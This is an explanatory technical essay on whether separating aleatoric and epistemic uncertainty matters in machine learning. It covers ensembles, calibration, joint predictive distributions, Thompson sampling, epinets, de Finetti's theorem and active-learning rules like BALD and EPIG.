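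The doctor has to trust the weights on the members. These make no difference for input A. For input B, treatment is the better choice as long as the first member has a weight of more than about 9%. Equal weights leave a wide margin, but a doctor with good reason to dismiss the first member should decide against treatment. Some analysts avoid choosing weights by describing epistemic uncertainty with intervals instead of probabilities. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) objects that it isn't clear how to base a decision on a combination of intervals and probabilities.

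Calibration provides a more practical guarantee. As Jessica Hullman (2024) explains in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*, a person who acts only on the prediction can do no better than treat calibrated probabilities as the true ones. Among patients with a calibrated forecast of 0.05, 5% are ill, so leaving them untreated costs 5 each on average, as the forecast implies. If 20% were ill, it would cost 20 each, and the hospital should have treated them all. The guarantee holds for the group, not for each patient, because calibrated forecasts can still assign the same probability to patients with different risks.

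Researchers can use outcomes to check whether a predictive distribution is calibrated, but they can rarely check a second-order distribution this way. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the loss functions proposed for training second-order predictors don't reward a faithful account of epistemic uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that epistemic uncertainty cannot be "priced in" when loss minimisation is the standard. This favours using total uncertainty alone, since that is the part data can correct. Hullman still sees value in the second-order distribution for communicating beliefs and finding faults in a model. As a reply to Hullman's post points out, however, researchers can test second-order predictions when several people independently label the same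 example.

### Why averaging helps even if nobody looks at the parts

Averaging the predictions of several networks often gives a better predictive distribution than using one network, and the user can then ignore how much the networks disagreed.

Suppose patient B turns out to have the disease. The first member's logarithmic loss is 0.01 bits and the second's is 6.64, an average of 3.33, while the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. With the Brier score, the members' average loss is 0.49 and the averaged forecast's is 0.25. The gain of 0.24 equals the variance of the members' probabilities, so it is zero for input A, where the members agree. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) uses this identity to interpret disagreement as the amount by which an ensemble improves on its typical member.

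McAfee and Barnes attribute the improvement to the convexity of proper losses, which means that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the members' losses. This is true of the logarithmic loss and the Brier score but not of the loss from every decision. Suppose two members put the probability of disease at 0.05 and 0.25, and the patient is healthy. Acting on the first forecast gives a loss of 0 and acting on the second a loss of 10, an average of 5. The averaged forecast of 0.15 leads to treatment and a loss of 10. If the patient is ill, acting on the averaged forecast gives a loss of 10, while the members' losses average 55. Over many such patients, averaging gives a lower total loss if more than 10% are ill.

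McAfee and Barnes also tested averaging in climate simulations. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each to predict which of four categories the El Niño cycle would be in, up to 24 months ahead. On average across these horizons, each ensemble beat every one of its members, and most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 networks. The advantage over the typical member grew in the simulated 21st century, when warming had made the inputs less like the training data.

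Averaging forecasts from members that are already well calibrated produces probabilities that are too cautious, because the average is more accurate than the members but can't be correspondingly sharper. At horizons of up to about three months, this gave the ensembles higher logarithmic and Brier losses than their best members. McAfee and Barnes largely corrected the problem by recalibrating the averaged forecast.

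### Producing total uncertainty directly

The simplest direct method uses the output probabilities of one ordinary network, whose training loss is already a proper scoring rule. But a large network can fit its training examples so closely that its probabilities on new examples are too extreme.

Recalibration adjusts the network's probabilities after training, using labelled data that wasn't in the training set. The usual version, temperature scaling, divides the network's class scores by a single constant before converting them into probabilities. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.91 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

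Conformal prediction produces intervals or sets of classes instead of probabilities. Suppose a company has 99 past deliveries that its model didn't train on. It ranks the model's errors on these deliveries by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 8 minutes. If the next delivery comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no more than 8 minutes. If the model predicts 30 minutes, the company can give an interval of 22 to 38 minutes. The 90% chance holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model gives wide intervals. But it is an average over all deliveries, and the actual chance may be lower for some kinds of address and higher for others. An interval also gives the user less information than a full distribution, which would let them weigh how likely each possible delay is against how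 much harm it would do.

None of these methods can tell input A from input B, and for the doctor's decision none of them needs to.

### How good are the direct methods?

On familiar data, a single network can be close to calibrated. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 94% of test images correctly. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034. On heavily corrupted versions of the images, accuracy fell to 56% and the calibration error rose to 0.323. Full ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration in both tests. BatchEnsemble, a method that uses fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights, behaved more like a single network.

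Recalibration doesn't solve this problem if it uses data from before the change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pre-trained models for satellite images by adding cloud to the images. Temperature scaling worked on clean images, but under heavy cloud one model's calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of classifiers built on top of the pre-trained models helped only partly. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which accounts for distance from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but it didn't restore calibration either.

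Ensembles are not always the best calibrated. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared methods on two small regression tasks. On one, a single network was the best calibrated both before and after the data shifted, although the ensemble had the best logarithmic loss after the shift. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025), a variant of the deep Gaussian process was better calibrated than an ensemble under shift, while the ensemble had the highest accuracy and lowest logarithmic loss on the unshifted classification task. When calibration and logarithmic loss favor different methods, logarithmic loss is usually more informative, because it also rewards forecasts that tell cases apart.

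The worst recent result for ensembles is from chemistry, in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), where 90% intervals from five-network ensembles contained only 34% to 84% of the true values. But each network predicted only a single number, a shortcut that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found inferior, so the intervals left out measurement noise. The result is evidence against treating disagreement among the networks as the total uncertainty, but only weak evidence about ensembles that also model noise. On some of the datasets, a single evidential network did no better, with intervals that contained 41% to 81% of the true values.

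Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate full ensembles as the gold standard, but note that some single-network methods achieve high quality with much less computation. This saving matters more as models grow. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that training or running several large models can take too much computation, and that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained one are often too similar for averaging to help much. Engineers who use an ensemble also have to tune it as a whole. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that the best settings for a single network, including its temperature, may not be the best for the ensemble.

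Failures under distribution shift show that a predictive distribution can't always be trusted, but they don't by themselves show that anyone needs to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If a network gives a probability of 0.99 to a class that is barely visible through cloud, its total uncertainty is wrong, and a better total would fix the decision. The climate study comes closest to a case for separation. At horizons beyond about 10 months, the networks' forecasts got worse under warming and their disagreement rose, but their average entropy fell slightly. However, McAfee and Barnes compared disagreement with this average entropy, not with the entropy of the averaged forecast, which includes the disagreement. Their results are a good reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network when the climate changes, whether or not the forecaster looks at the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

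## What changes when many outcomes depend on the same unknown?

The proof that a doctor can ignore the ensemble's disagreement applies only to one patient at a time. Suppose two patients have the same scan, and their outcomes are independent once we know which ensemble member is right. If the scan is input A, both members give each patient a 0.5 probability of disease, so the probability that both patients are ill is 0.25. If the scan is input B, one member gives a 0.98 probability that both patients are ill and the other gives 0.0001, for an average of 0.49.

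| Probability that | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| a given patient is ill | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both are ill | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| exactly one is ill | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| neither is ill | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| one is ill, if the other turns out to be | 0.5 | 0.98 |

A joint predictive distribution gives the probabilities of combinations of outcomes, either across several inputs or repeated at one input. Researchers call the prediction for a single outcome "marginal".

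The difference matters when the loss depends on both patients' outcomes together. Say the hospital has one free intensive-care bed and can reserve a second for a loss of 30. If both patients are ill and there is only one bed, the loss is 100. Without the reservation, the expected loss is 25 for two patients with scan A and 49 for two with scan B, so the hospital should reserve the second bed only for B. The losses from deciding whether to treat each patient add up separately, so the same treatment is still best for both scans.

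The gap between 0.25 and 0.49 is a familiar quantity. If member $\theta$ gives class 1 a probability of $q_\theta$, and $\bar q$ is the average over members, then

$$P(y_1=1,\,y_2=1\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[q_\theta^2]=\bar q^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta).$$

The last term is the epistemic part of the variance decomposition and also the covariance between two outcomes at the same input. It is 0 for A and 0.24 for B.

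Researchers can also use pairs of outcomes to distinguish the forecasts for A and B, which they can't do with single outcomes. Suppose that for many scans like B, one member or the other is right, each equally often. The joint forecast for B then has an average loss of 1.14 bits per pair, while a forecast that treats the two patients' outcomes as independent fair coin flips has a loss of 2 bits. If the outcomes are in fact like independent fair coin flips, the forecast for B has the higher loss, 3.84 bits compared with 2.

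### Redundant systems and shared faults

The same arithmetic applies to the reliability of machines. If 100 devices each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. If the only possible cause is a fault that all the devices share, that chance is 1%, but the fault makes all 100 fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

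Many real cases lie in between. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the design is sound, in which case each device has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the design has a flaw, that chance rises to 9.1%. Each device still has a 1% chance of failing overall.

| Probability that | Independent failures | Possible design flaw | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| a given device fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| at least one of 100 fails | 63% | 19% | 1% |
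| both devices in a pair fail | 0.01% | 0.083% | 1% |

TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes series systems, which fail if any component fails, from parallel systems, which fail only if every component does. If the devices might all share a design flaw, a series system of 100 devices is less likely to fail than it would be if the devices failed independently with the same individual failure probabilities, but a parallel pair is more likely to fail.

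Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this dependence a more important reason to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty than knowing which uncertainties can be reduced. If the engineers knew whether the design was sound, one device's failure wouldn't change their estimates for the others. Since they don't know, each failure makes a design flaw more likely and raises the failure probability of every other device. An engineer who merges both kinds of uncertainty into a single 1% failure probability and squares it gets a 0.01% chance that both devices in a parallel pair fail, about an eighth of the correct figure.

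Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also consider a single structure over time, where the same mistake can occur. Instead of 100 devices, there are 100 years, and in each year a random load might bring down a bridge of uncertain strength. Treating the years as independent gives a 63% chance of collapse within the century instead of 19%. It also ignores that each year of survival is evidence that the bridge is strong. After 20 years without a collapse, the chance of one in the next year has fallen from 1% to about 0.25%.

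The mistake in both examples is to average first and multiply afterwards. An engineer who calculates the system's failure probability for a sound design and for a flawed one, and then averages the two results, gets the right answer without labelling any uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic.

Li and colleagues warn that blending aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can bias a reliability analysis. In their example, a structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, giving a failure probability of 0.27%. If engineers are unsure of those four numbers, the failure probability is also uncertain. They can safely use its average when making a decision about one structure based on expected loss. But if several structures share the same uncertain estimates, the spread around that average affects how likely they are to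 fail together. Nuclear risk analysts call this a state-of-knowledge correlation, and the Electric Power Research Institute has published guidance on handling it.

Outcomes can also depend on each other when the odds are known. An earthquake can destroy every device in a building even if its probability is known exactly. Similarly, two people approaching each other in a corridor may each be equally likely to step to their own left or right. A model that treats their choices as independent would predict a collision half the time, but people usually coordinate. No amount of training data would show which side a particular pair will choose. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of systems that forecast how people move, notes that separate forecasts for each person can contradict the joint distribution in this way. A label that identifies only epistemic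 uncertainty would not cover these cases.

### What accurate joint predictions guarantee

The most general result in *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) applies to any decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a given set of outcomes. Let $d$ be the extra logarithmic loss (using natural logarithms) from predicting those outcomes with an approximate joint distribution instead of the ideal one that the data support. Someone who picks the best action according to the approximation then loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. If $d$ is 0.02, they lose at most 0.2. Accurate marginal predictions give no such guarantee when the reward depends on a combination of outcomes.

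To show this, Wen and colleagues describe a hypothetical film service that has to recommend two of four films to a new user. The user is equally likely to be either of two types.

| Probability of liking | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if the user is type 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| if the user is type 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| if the type is unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

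Films 3 and 4 have the best marginal predictions, but a user of either type has about a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 look worse individually, yet the user is almost certain to like one of them. A service that wants the user to like at least one film should therefore recommend films 1 and 2. If it wants to maximise the expected number of films the user likes, it should recommend films 3 and 4, and the marginal predictions are enough to make that choice. Wen and colleagues admit that the example "labours an obvious point", but they emphasise that a user's reactions to different films are independent once the type is known, so all of the dependence comes from ignorance about the user.

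Joint predictions can matter even when a learner's only task is to make good marginal ones. Suppose a learner sees cases one at a time, updates its parameters after each and then discards the case. Before it sees any patients with scans A or B, it should predict 0.5 for both. After seeing one ill patient with each scan, it should still predict 0.5 for A but 0.98 for B. A learner that had stored only the two forecasts of 0.5 would have no basis for updating them differently. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner's total excess loss over the remaining cases is at most $\varepsilon$, its parameters must retain all but $\varepsilon$ of the information in past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. Keeping all the data would satisfy this condition, but that is often impractical for large systems.

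### Bandits and Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, sees its reward and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Wen and colleagues describe a bandit problem in which every action except one gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.5, like input A. The remaining action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, so it is an extreme version of input B.

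The best plan is to try the unknown action first and stay with it if it gives a reward. Over 100 rounds, this plan yields an average total reward of 74.75, compared with 50 from the known actions. But the marginal prediction is the same for every action, so a learner that has only marginal predictions can do no better than choose at random. With 100 actions, choosing at random would take 100 rounds on average to reach the unknown one.

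Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, uses the joint distribution to avoid this. In each round, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates its beliefs based on the reward. Here, half of the draws imply that the unknown action always gives a reward, so the learner tries it within two rounds on average, however many actions there are. If the action gives a reward, the learner keeps taking it, and if not, the learner never tries it again. The learner only has to draw hypotheses that each cover all the actions and all future rounds, and it never calculates how much of its uncertainty is epistemic.

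Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are enough to explore well. In their version of Thompson sampling, the learner imagines $\tau$ outcomes for each of $K$ actions, infers the actions' success rates from these, and picks the action with the highest rate. If the joint predictions have an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in every round, the expected reward lost over $T$ rounds, compared with always taking the best action, is at most

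$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\log K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)T.$$

The square root at the front is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and it grows more slowly than $T$. The $\varepsilon$ term comes from errors in the predictions, and the $\tau$ term comes from imagining only a limited number of outcomes. With 10 actions and 10 imagined outcomes, the $\tau$ term alone allows a loss of 2.2 per round, although the loss in a round can't exceed 1. Reducing the $\tau$ term to 0.1 per round takes 5,000 imagined outcomes. The theorem therefore shows that good joint predictions are enough in principle, but its bound is too loose to show how many outcomes a practical method needs to predict together.

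### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the deep learning methods then in use could predict combinations of outcomes. They created random classification problems with two input features and two classes, using small networks with random weights to set the true probabilities. They trained each method on data sets of various sizes, at three noise levels. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could estimate each method's excess logarithmic loss, both for single test outcomes and for ten at once.

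The comparison included a single network, a standard ensemble and dropout sampling. Bayes by Backprop learns an approximate distribution for every weight, a hypermodel turns random numbers into the weights of another network, and Langevin sampling draws weights by adding noise to the training steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Excess loss, one outcome | Excess loss, ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
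| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout sampling | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were almost tied on single outcomes. On ten outcomes predicted together, the standard ensemble, dropout sampling and Bayes by Backprop did about as well as a single network, which has to treat the outcomes as independent. Their second-order distributions, which are the point of these methods, therefore contained very little useful information about which outcomes go together. Langevin sampling did best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

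Adding prior functions to the ensemble cut its loss on ten outcomes by a quarter. A prior function is a network with fixed random weights whose output is added to that of the trained network. Each ensemble member has a different one. Near the training examples, the trained network learns to compensate for the prior function, so the members make similar predictions. Where data are scarce, the prior functions keep the predictions different. The improvement was largest with small training sets.

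Osband and colleagues then ran each method except Langevin sampling, which was too slow, on bandit problems with 1,000 actions and 50 input features. Each method chose actions by Thompson sampling for 50,000 rounds. The total reward lost correlated with the excess loss on ten outcomes (0.69), but not significantly with the excess loss on one (−0.12).

The first correlation is good evidence that joint predictions matter for this task. The second is weaker evidence that marginal predictions don't matter, because the methods' marginal losses varied so little that a correlation would have been hard to detect. Thompson sampling also relies on joint predictions by design, so another way of choosing actions might have given a different ranking. Two of the methods that did well, hypermodels and prior functions, came from the same group that ran the tests. The rankings did hold up when the group changed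 the size and type of the networks that generated the problems.

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021), whom Wen and colleagues cite, had found joint scores much less informative, describing them as "determined almost entirely by the marginal log-likelihood scores". The number of input features may explain this. With only two features, ten random inputs often lie close enough together to share the same unknowns, but with hundreds of features, most of the inputs are largely unrelated. *Evaluating high-order predictive distributions in deep learning* (2022), a follow-up to the testbed, shows that the number of outcomes a test must combine to tell good methods from bad ones rises steeply with the number of features. It proposes dyadic sampling, which concentrates the test on random pairs of inputs. This distinguished the methods efficiently on synthetic and real data.

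### Epistemic neural networks and later uses

Large ensembles require a lot of computation, so members of the testbed group also developed epistemic neural networks, which make joint predictions with less. An epistemic neural network takes a random quantity $z$, the epistemic index, along with its usual input. Each value of $z$ stands for one hypothesis. Keeping $z$ fixed while changing the input gives a consistent set of predictions, and repeating this with new values of $z$ gives the joint predictive distribution. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the member's number.

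The best-known design is the epinet, which adds two small networks to a large one:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+g(\tilde x,z)+g_0(\tilde x,z).$$

Here $\mu$ is the large network's prediction, $\tilde x$ is its internal representation of the input, $g$ is a small trained network and $g_0$ is a fixed prior function. The user can draw another hypothesis by rerunning only the small networks.

In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) applied epinets to drug discovery, where chemists make and test molecules in batches. If the aim is to find at least one very potent molecule, a batch of nearly identical molecules is a poor choice, because one wrong guess about the chemistry could make them all fail. On synthetic problems, epinets with different prior functions had similar marginal losses but different joint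 losses. The researchers pretrained the best prior function on random functions meant to resemble real potency measurements.

They then searched a set of 46,000 molecules that included 13,201 known inhibitors of the protein EGFR. The pretrained epinet found a molecule as potent as a greedy strategy's best in a fifth as many rounds. On real molecules from a library at their company, Terray Therapeutics, it needed up to ten times fewer rounds. The EGFR test favoured the method because they had generated the other molecules' potencies with a Gaussian process, the kind of random function they used for pretraining. A greedy strategy also doesn't hedge, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better joint predictions from that of a better rule for choosing batches.

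Their work also suggests that small ensembles are inadequate for estimating how good the best molecule in a batch will be. The number of hypotheses has to grow with the square of the batch size, and an ensemble of five networks provides only five.

Researchers have since attached such components to much larger models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds 100 prior functions and 100 small trained networks to a reward model with about nine billion parameters, which scores a language model's answers. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a learner that has to rely on past data, and uses an epinet to sample values for all available actions together.

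*LAMB* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) gives a language-model agent a memory that holds several weighted hypotheses about its surroundings. Suppose a laptop is either in a drawer or on a shelf, with equal probability. If the agent stored these as independent probabilities of 0.5, it would assign a 25% chance to the laptop being in both places and a 25% chance to it being in neither. Storing two equally weighted hypotheses, one with the laptop in the drawer and the other with it on the shelf, avoids this error. LAMB succeeded on 83.5% of tasks in the simulated environment ScienceWorld, compared with 61.5% for an agent that keeps a text summary of its progress. But the two agents differ in much more than how they represent joint probabilities, so the gain can't be credited to that alone.

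### De Finetti's theorem and what each side can claim

Using a joint predictive distribution doesn't require labeling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. But a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s shows that the joint distribution can contain the whole second-order distribution.

A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if changing their order doesn't change the probability of the sequence. For patients with the same scan, for example, "ill, ill, healthy" might be exactly as probable as "healthy, ill, ill". De Finetti's representation theorem states that for any endless exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, there is exactly one distribution $\mu$ over a number $q$ between 0 and 1 such that

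$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int_0^1 q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}\,d\mu(q),$$

where $k$ is the number of ones among the first $n$ outcomes. Anyone who considers the order irrelevant must therefore make the same predictions as someone tossing a coin of unknown bias $q$, and $\mu$ is the second-order distribution over that bias. For input A, $\mu$ puts all its weight on 0.5. For input B, it puts half on 0.99 and half on 0.01. The prediction for one outcome reveals the mean of $\mu$, the prediction for a pair also reveals its variance, and longer sequences gradually reveal the rest.

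Wen and colleagues prove a related result for learners that predict from many different inputs. Under certain technical conditions, as the number of outcomes grows, the error in the joint predictions approaches the error in the learner's beliefs about the whole relationship between inputs and outcomes.

De Finetti's theorem requires an endless sequence, and its conclusion can fail for a finite one. The laptop's two possible places form an exchangeable pair, since "drawer but not shelf" is as probable as "shelf but not drawer". But a coin of unknown bias couldn't produce this pair, because it can't make two outcomes less likely to occur together than if they were independent. The theorem also requires that order not matter, and some models' predictions depend on order. *JoLT* (2025) has a language model predict several columns of a table one after another, each time conditioning on the values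 already predicted. This gives a joint distribution without an explicit second-order one, but the probabilities depend on the order of the columns. If a model's predictions for repeated outcomes depended on their order in this way, the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

Supporters of the separation can fairly claim that a predictive distribution for each input is not enough for these problems, because it omits the information that distinguishes A from B. For repeated outcomes at one input, a full joint distribution determines the epistemic part exactly. Critics can fairly reply that the decision still depends only on probabilities of observable outcomes. The one-decision proof works unchanged if $y$ stands for a whole combination of outcomes, and proper scoring rules can test the probabilities of those combinations against data.

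However, an aleatoric and an epistemic number for each input would not be enough for either side. In the film example, films 1 and 2 both have almost no aleatoric uncertainty and almost 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the service replaces film 2 with another film that type 1 users love and type 2 users hate. The new film has the same two numbers as the old one and, taken alone, the same second-order distribution. But the chance that the user likes at least one of the pair falls from almost 100% to 50%, so the service should now recommend films 3 and 4.

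## Does choosing what data to collect need the separation?

Supporters of the separation cite data collection more often than any other use. Suppose a hospital has thousands of unlabelled scans and can pay an expert to diagnose 100 of them. More labels can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, so the obvious plan is to label the scans with the highest epistemic uncertainty. This is an example of active learning, which uses the model to choose which examples people label next.

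### What a label is worth

Suppose the model only has to name the more likely class, and each error has a loss of 1. For inputs A and B, either answer has an expected loss of 0.5. If someone revealed which ensemble member was right, the expected loss would stay at 0.5 for A but fall to 0.01 for B. The value of information is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best action, so here it is 0 for A and 0.49 for B.

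A label for scan B nearly identifies the right member. If one patient with scan B is ill, the forecast for the next rises to 0.98, as in the joint prediction. The expected loss falls to 0.02, a reduction of 0.48 for every later patient with that scan. A thousand labels for scan A would not reduce the expected loss at all. A rule that uses only the predictive distribution gives no basis for choosing between these labels.

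### How the most uncertain input can waste the budget

Researchers call a rule for choosing the next label an acquisition rule. A simple one picks the input whose predictive distribution has the highest entropy:

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_x H[p(y\mid x)].$$

Margin sampling picks the input with the smallest gap between its two most probable classes. The variation ratio, which *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) also considers, picks the input whose most probable class has the lowest probability. With two classes, all three rules pick the input whose probability is closest to 0.5.

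Suppose four members of a five-model ensemble give a scan a 0.99 probability of disease and the fifth gives it 0.01. The averaged prediction is 0.79, with an entropy of 0.73 bits, of which 0.65 are epistemic. A label would settle most of this disagreement. But the highest-entropy rule picks scan A first, because its entropy is 1 bit, and then every other scan like A, because labeling these scans never lowers their entropy. If one scan in ten resembles A and the hospital can label only one in ten, it may use all its labels on scans that don't improve the model.

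Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has the same problem. When rewards are rare, engineers often add a curiosity bonus, such as the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. An agent with this bonus may stop in front of a television that shows random images, because its predictions there never improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits this "noisy-TV problem" to Burda and colleagues (2018), and describes a second version in which the agent can turn on the television by pressing a button. If the bonus is the logarithmic loss, scan A gives 1 bit per patient forever. Scan B gives 1 bit for the first patient but only about 0.08 bits per patient once the agent knows which member is right.

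An agent can avoid the trap without quantifying either kind of uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* rewards learning progress instead of error, and progress is zero for A and positive for B. Thompson sampling also avoids the trap, because an action whose outcome is pure noise has the same outcome distribution under every hypothesis. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent visited every part of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy television. Its bonus came from learned representations of how states follow one another. But the paper compares the agent's coverage only with the maximum possible, so the result doesn't show that the television would have trapped a simpler agent.

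*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) starts from the separation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One of its two test environments contains butterflies that move at random. Their movements carry no information about the environment's parameters, so a bonus for information gain should ignore them. In practice, the researchers left the butterflies out of the agent's count of new situations, so the researchers identified the noise, not the agent. The environments were also an easy test, since a standard novelty bonus that included the butterflies succeeded in both.

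### Information about the parameters

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule that picks the label that should reveal the most about the model's parameters. They called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. With $D$ for the data so far,

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H[p(\theta\mid D)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta\mid D,x,y)]\big]=H[p(y\mid x,D)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big].$$

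The first expression is the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters. For B, a label changes the members' weights from equal to 0.99 and 0.01. This cuts the entropy over the members from 1 bit to 0.08, so the score is 0.92. For A, the entropy stays at 1 bit and the score is 0. Calculating the first expression directly would require a new posterior for every candidate and every possible label. The second expression has the same value but needs only the predictions the model already makes. It is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition, so BALD uses the separation directly.

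Houlsby and colleagues also explain when the separation makes no difference. Earlier researchers had designed entropy sampling for regression problems with the same amount of noise at every input. The last term of the formula is then constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which input ranks first. In classification the noise usually varies, and entropy sampling can keep selecting inputs from the noisiest region.

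BALD also has weaknesses. It does not account for the decision the model is meant to inform, as two more pairs of forecasts show.

| Members' probabilities of class 1 | BALD (bits) | Value of knowing the right member, at a loss of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (input A) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 (input B) | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

When the members give class 1 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, both predict class 1, so knowing which is right wouldn't change the predicted class. BALD still ranks this input above the one where the members predict different classes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* tested a version of epistemic uncertainty that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. Of the versions compared, this one needed the fewest labels on every dataset shown.

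BALD also scores each label as if it were the only one to be collected. Retraining a deep network after every label is slow, so users usually request labels in batches, choosing the examples with the highest scores. If the pool contains 100 scans like B, each scores 0.92 bits, for a total of 92. But together their labels can provide at most 1 bit about which of two members is right, and the first few provide nearly all of it. *BatchBALD* (2019) scores the whole batch jointly to avoid selecting near-copies.

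### Information about predictions

Some information about a model's parameters is irrelevant to every prediction people need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. Someone needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1 but collects more and more data at inputs ever further from that range. The information about the parameters grows without limit, while the information about the predictions shrinks to zero.

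The same thing can happen in ordinary practice. A larger pool of unlabelled data contains more unusual examples, which tend to have high BALD scores. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD produced less accurate models as the pool grew, and they warn that it can do worse than random selection on messy data.

Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. If $x_*$ is a random input from the population on which the model will be used and $y_*$ is its label, then

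$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\big].$$

This is the average amount of information the new label would give about the label of a future case. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), David MacKay introduced the same quantity in 1992 under another name.

If every future patient has scan B, a label for B has an EPIG of 0.86 bits, slightly below its BALD score of 0.92 because the next patient's outcome is a little noisy. If only one future patient in 100 has scan B, and the members' disagreement about B has no bearing on other scans, EPIG falls to 0.009 bits while BALD stays the same. In tests by Bickford Smith and colleagues, EPIG had its largest advantage over BALD when much of the pool was irrelevant, but it also tended to do better when the pool matched the population.

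EPIG depends only on the joint predictive distribution of two labels. A learner with good joint predictions could calculate it without estimating aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty for either input.

### Expected uncertainty reduction

BALD and EPIG are both special cases of a quantity in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which has the same lead author as the EPIG paper. Let $h$ again be the expected loss of the best action, $p_n$ the model's prediction after $n$ observations, and $\pi$ a policy for collecting $m$ more. The expected uncertainty reduction is

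$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new data}\mid\pi}\big[h[p_n]-h[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

As $m$ grows without limit, this becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the expected value of whatever remains is the irreducible part:

$$\underbrace{h[p_n]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,\infty)}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new data}\mid\pi}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

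Making this split requires specifying a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. The learning method doesn't have to be Bayesian or produce a second-order distribution.

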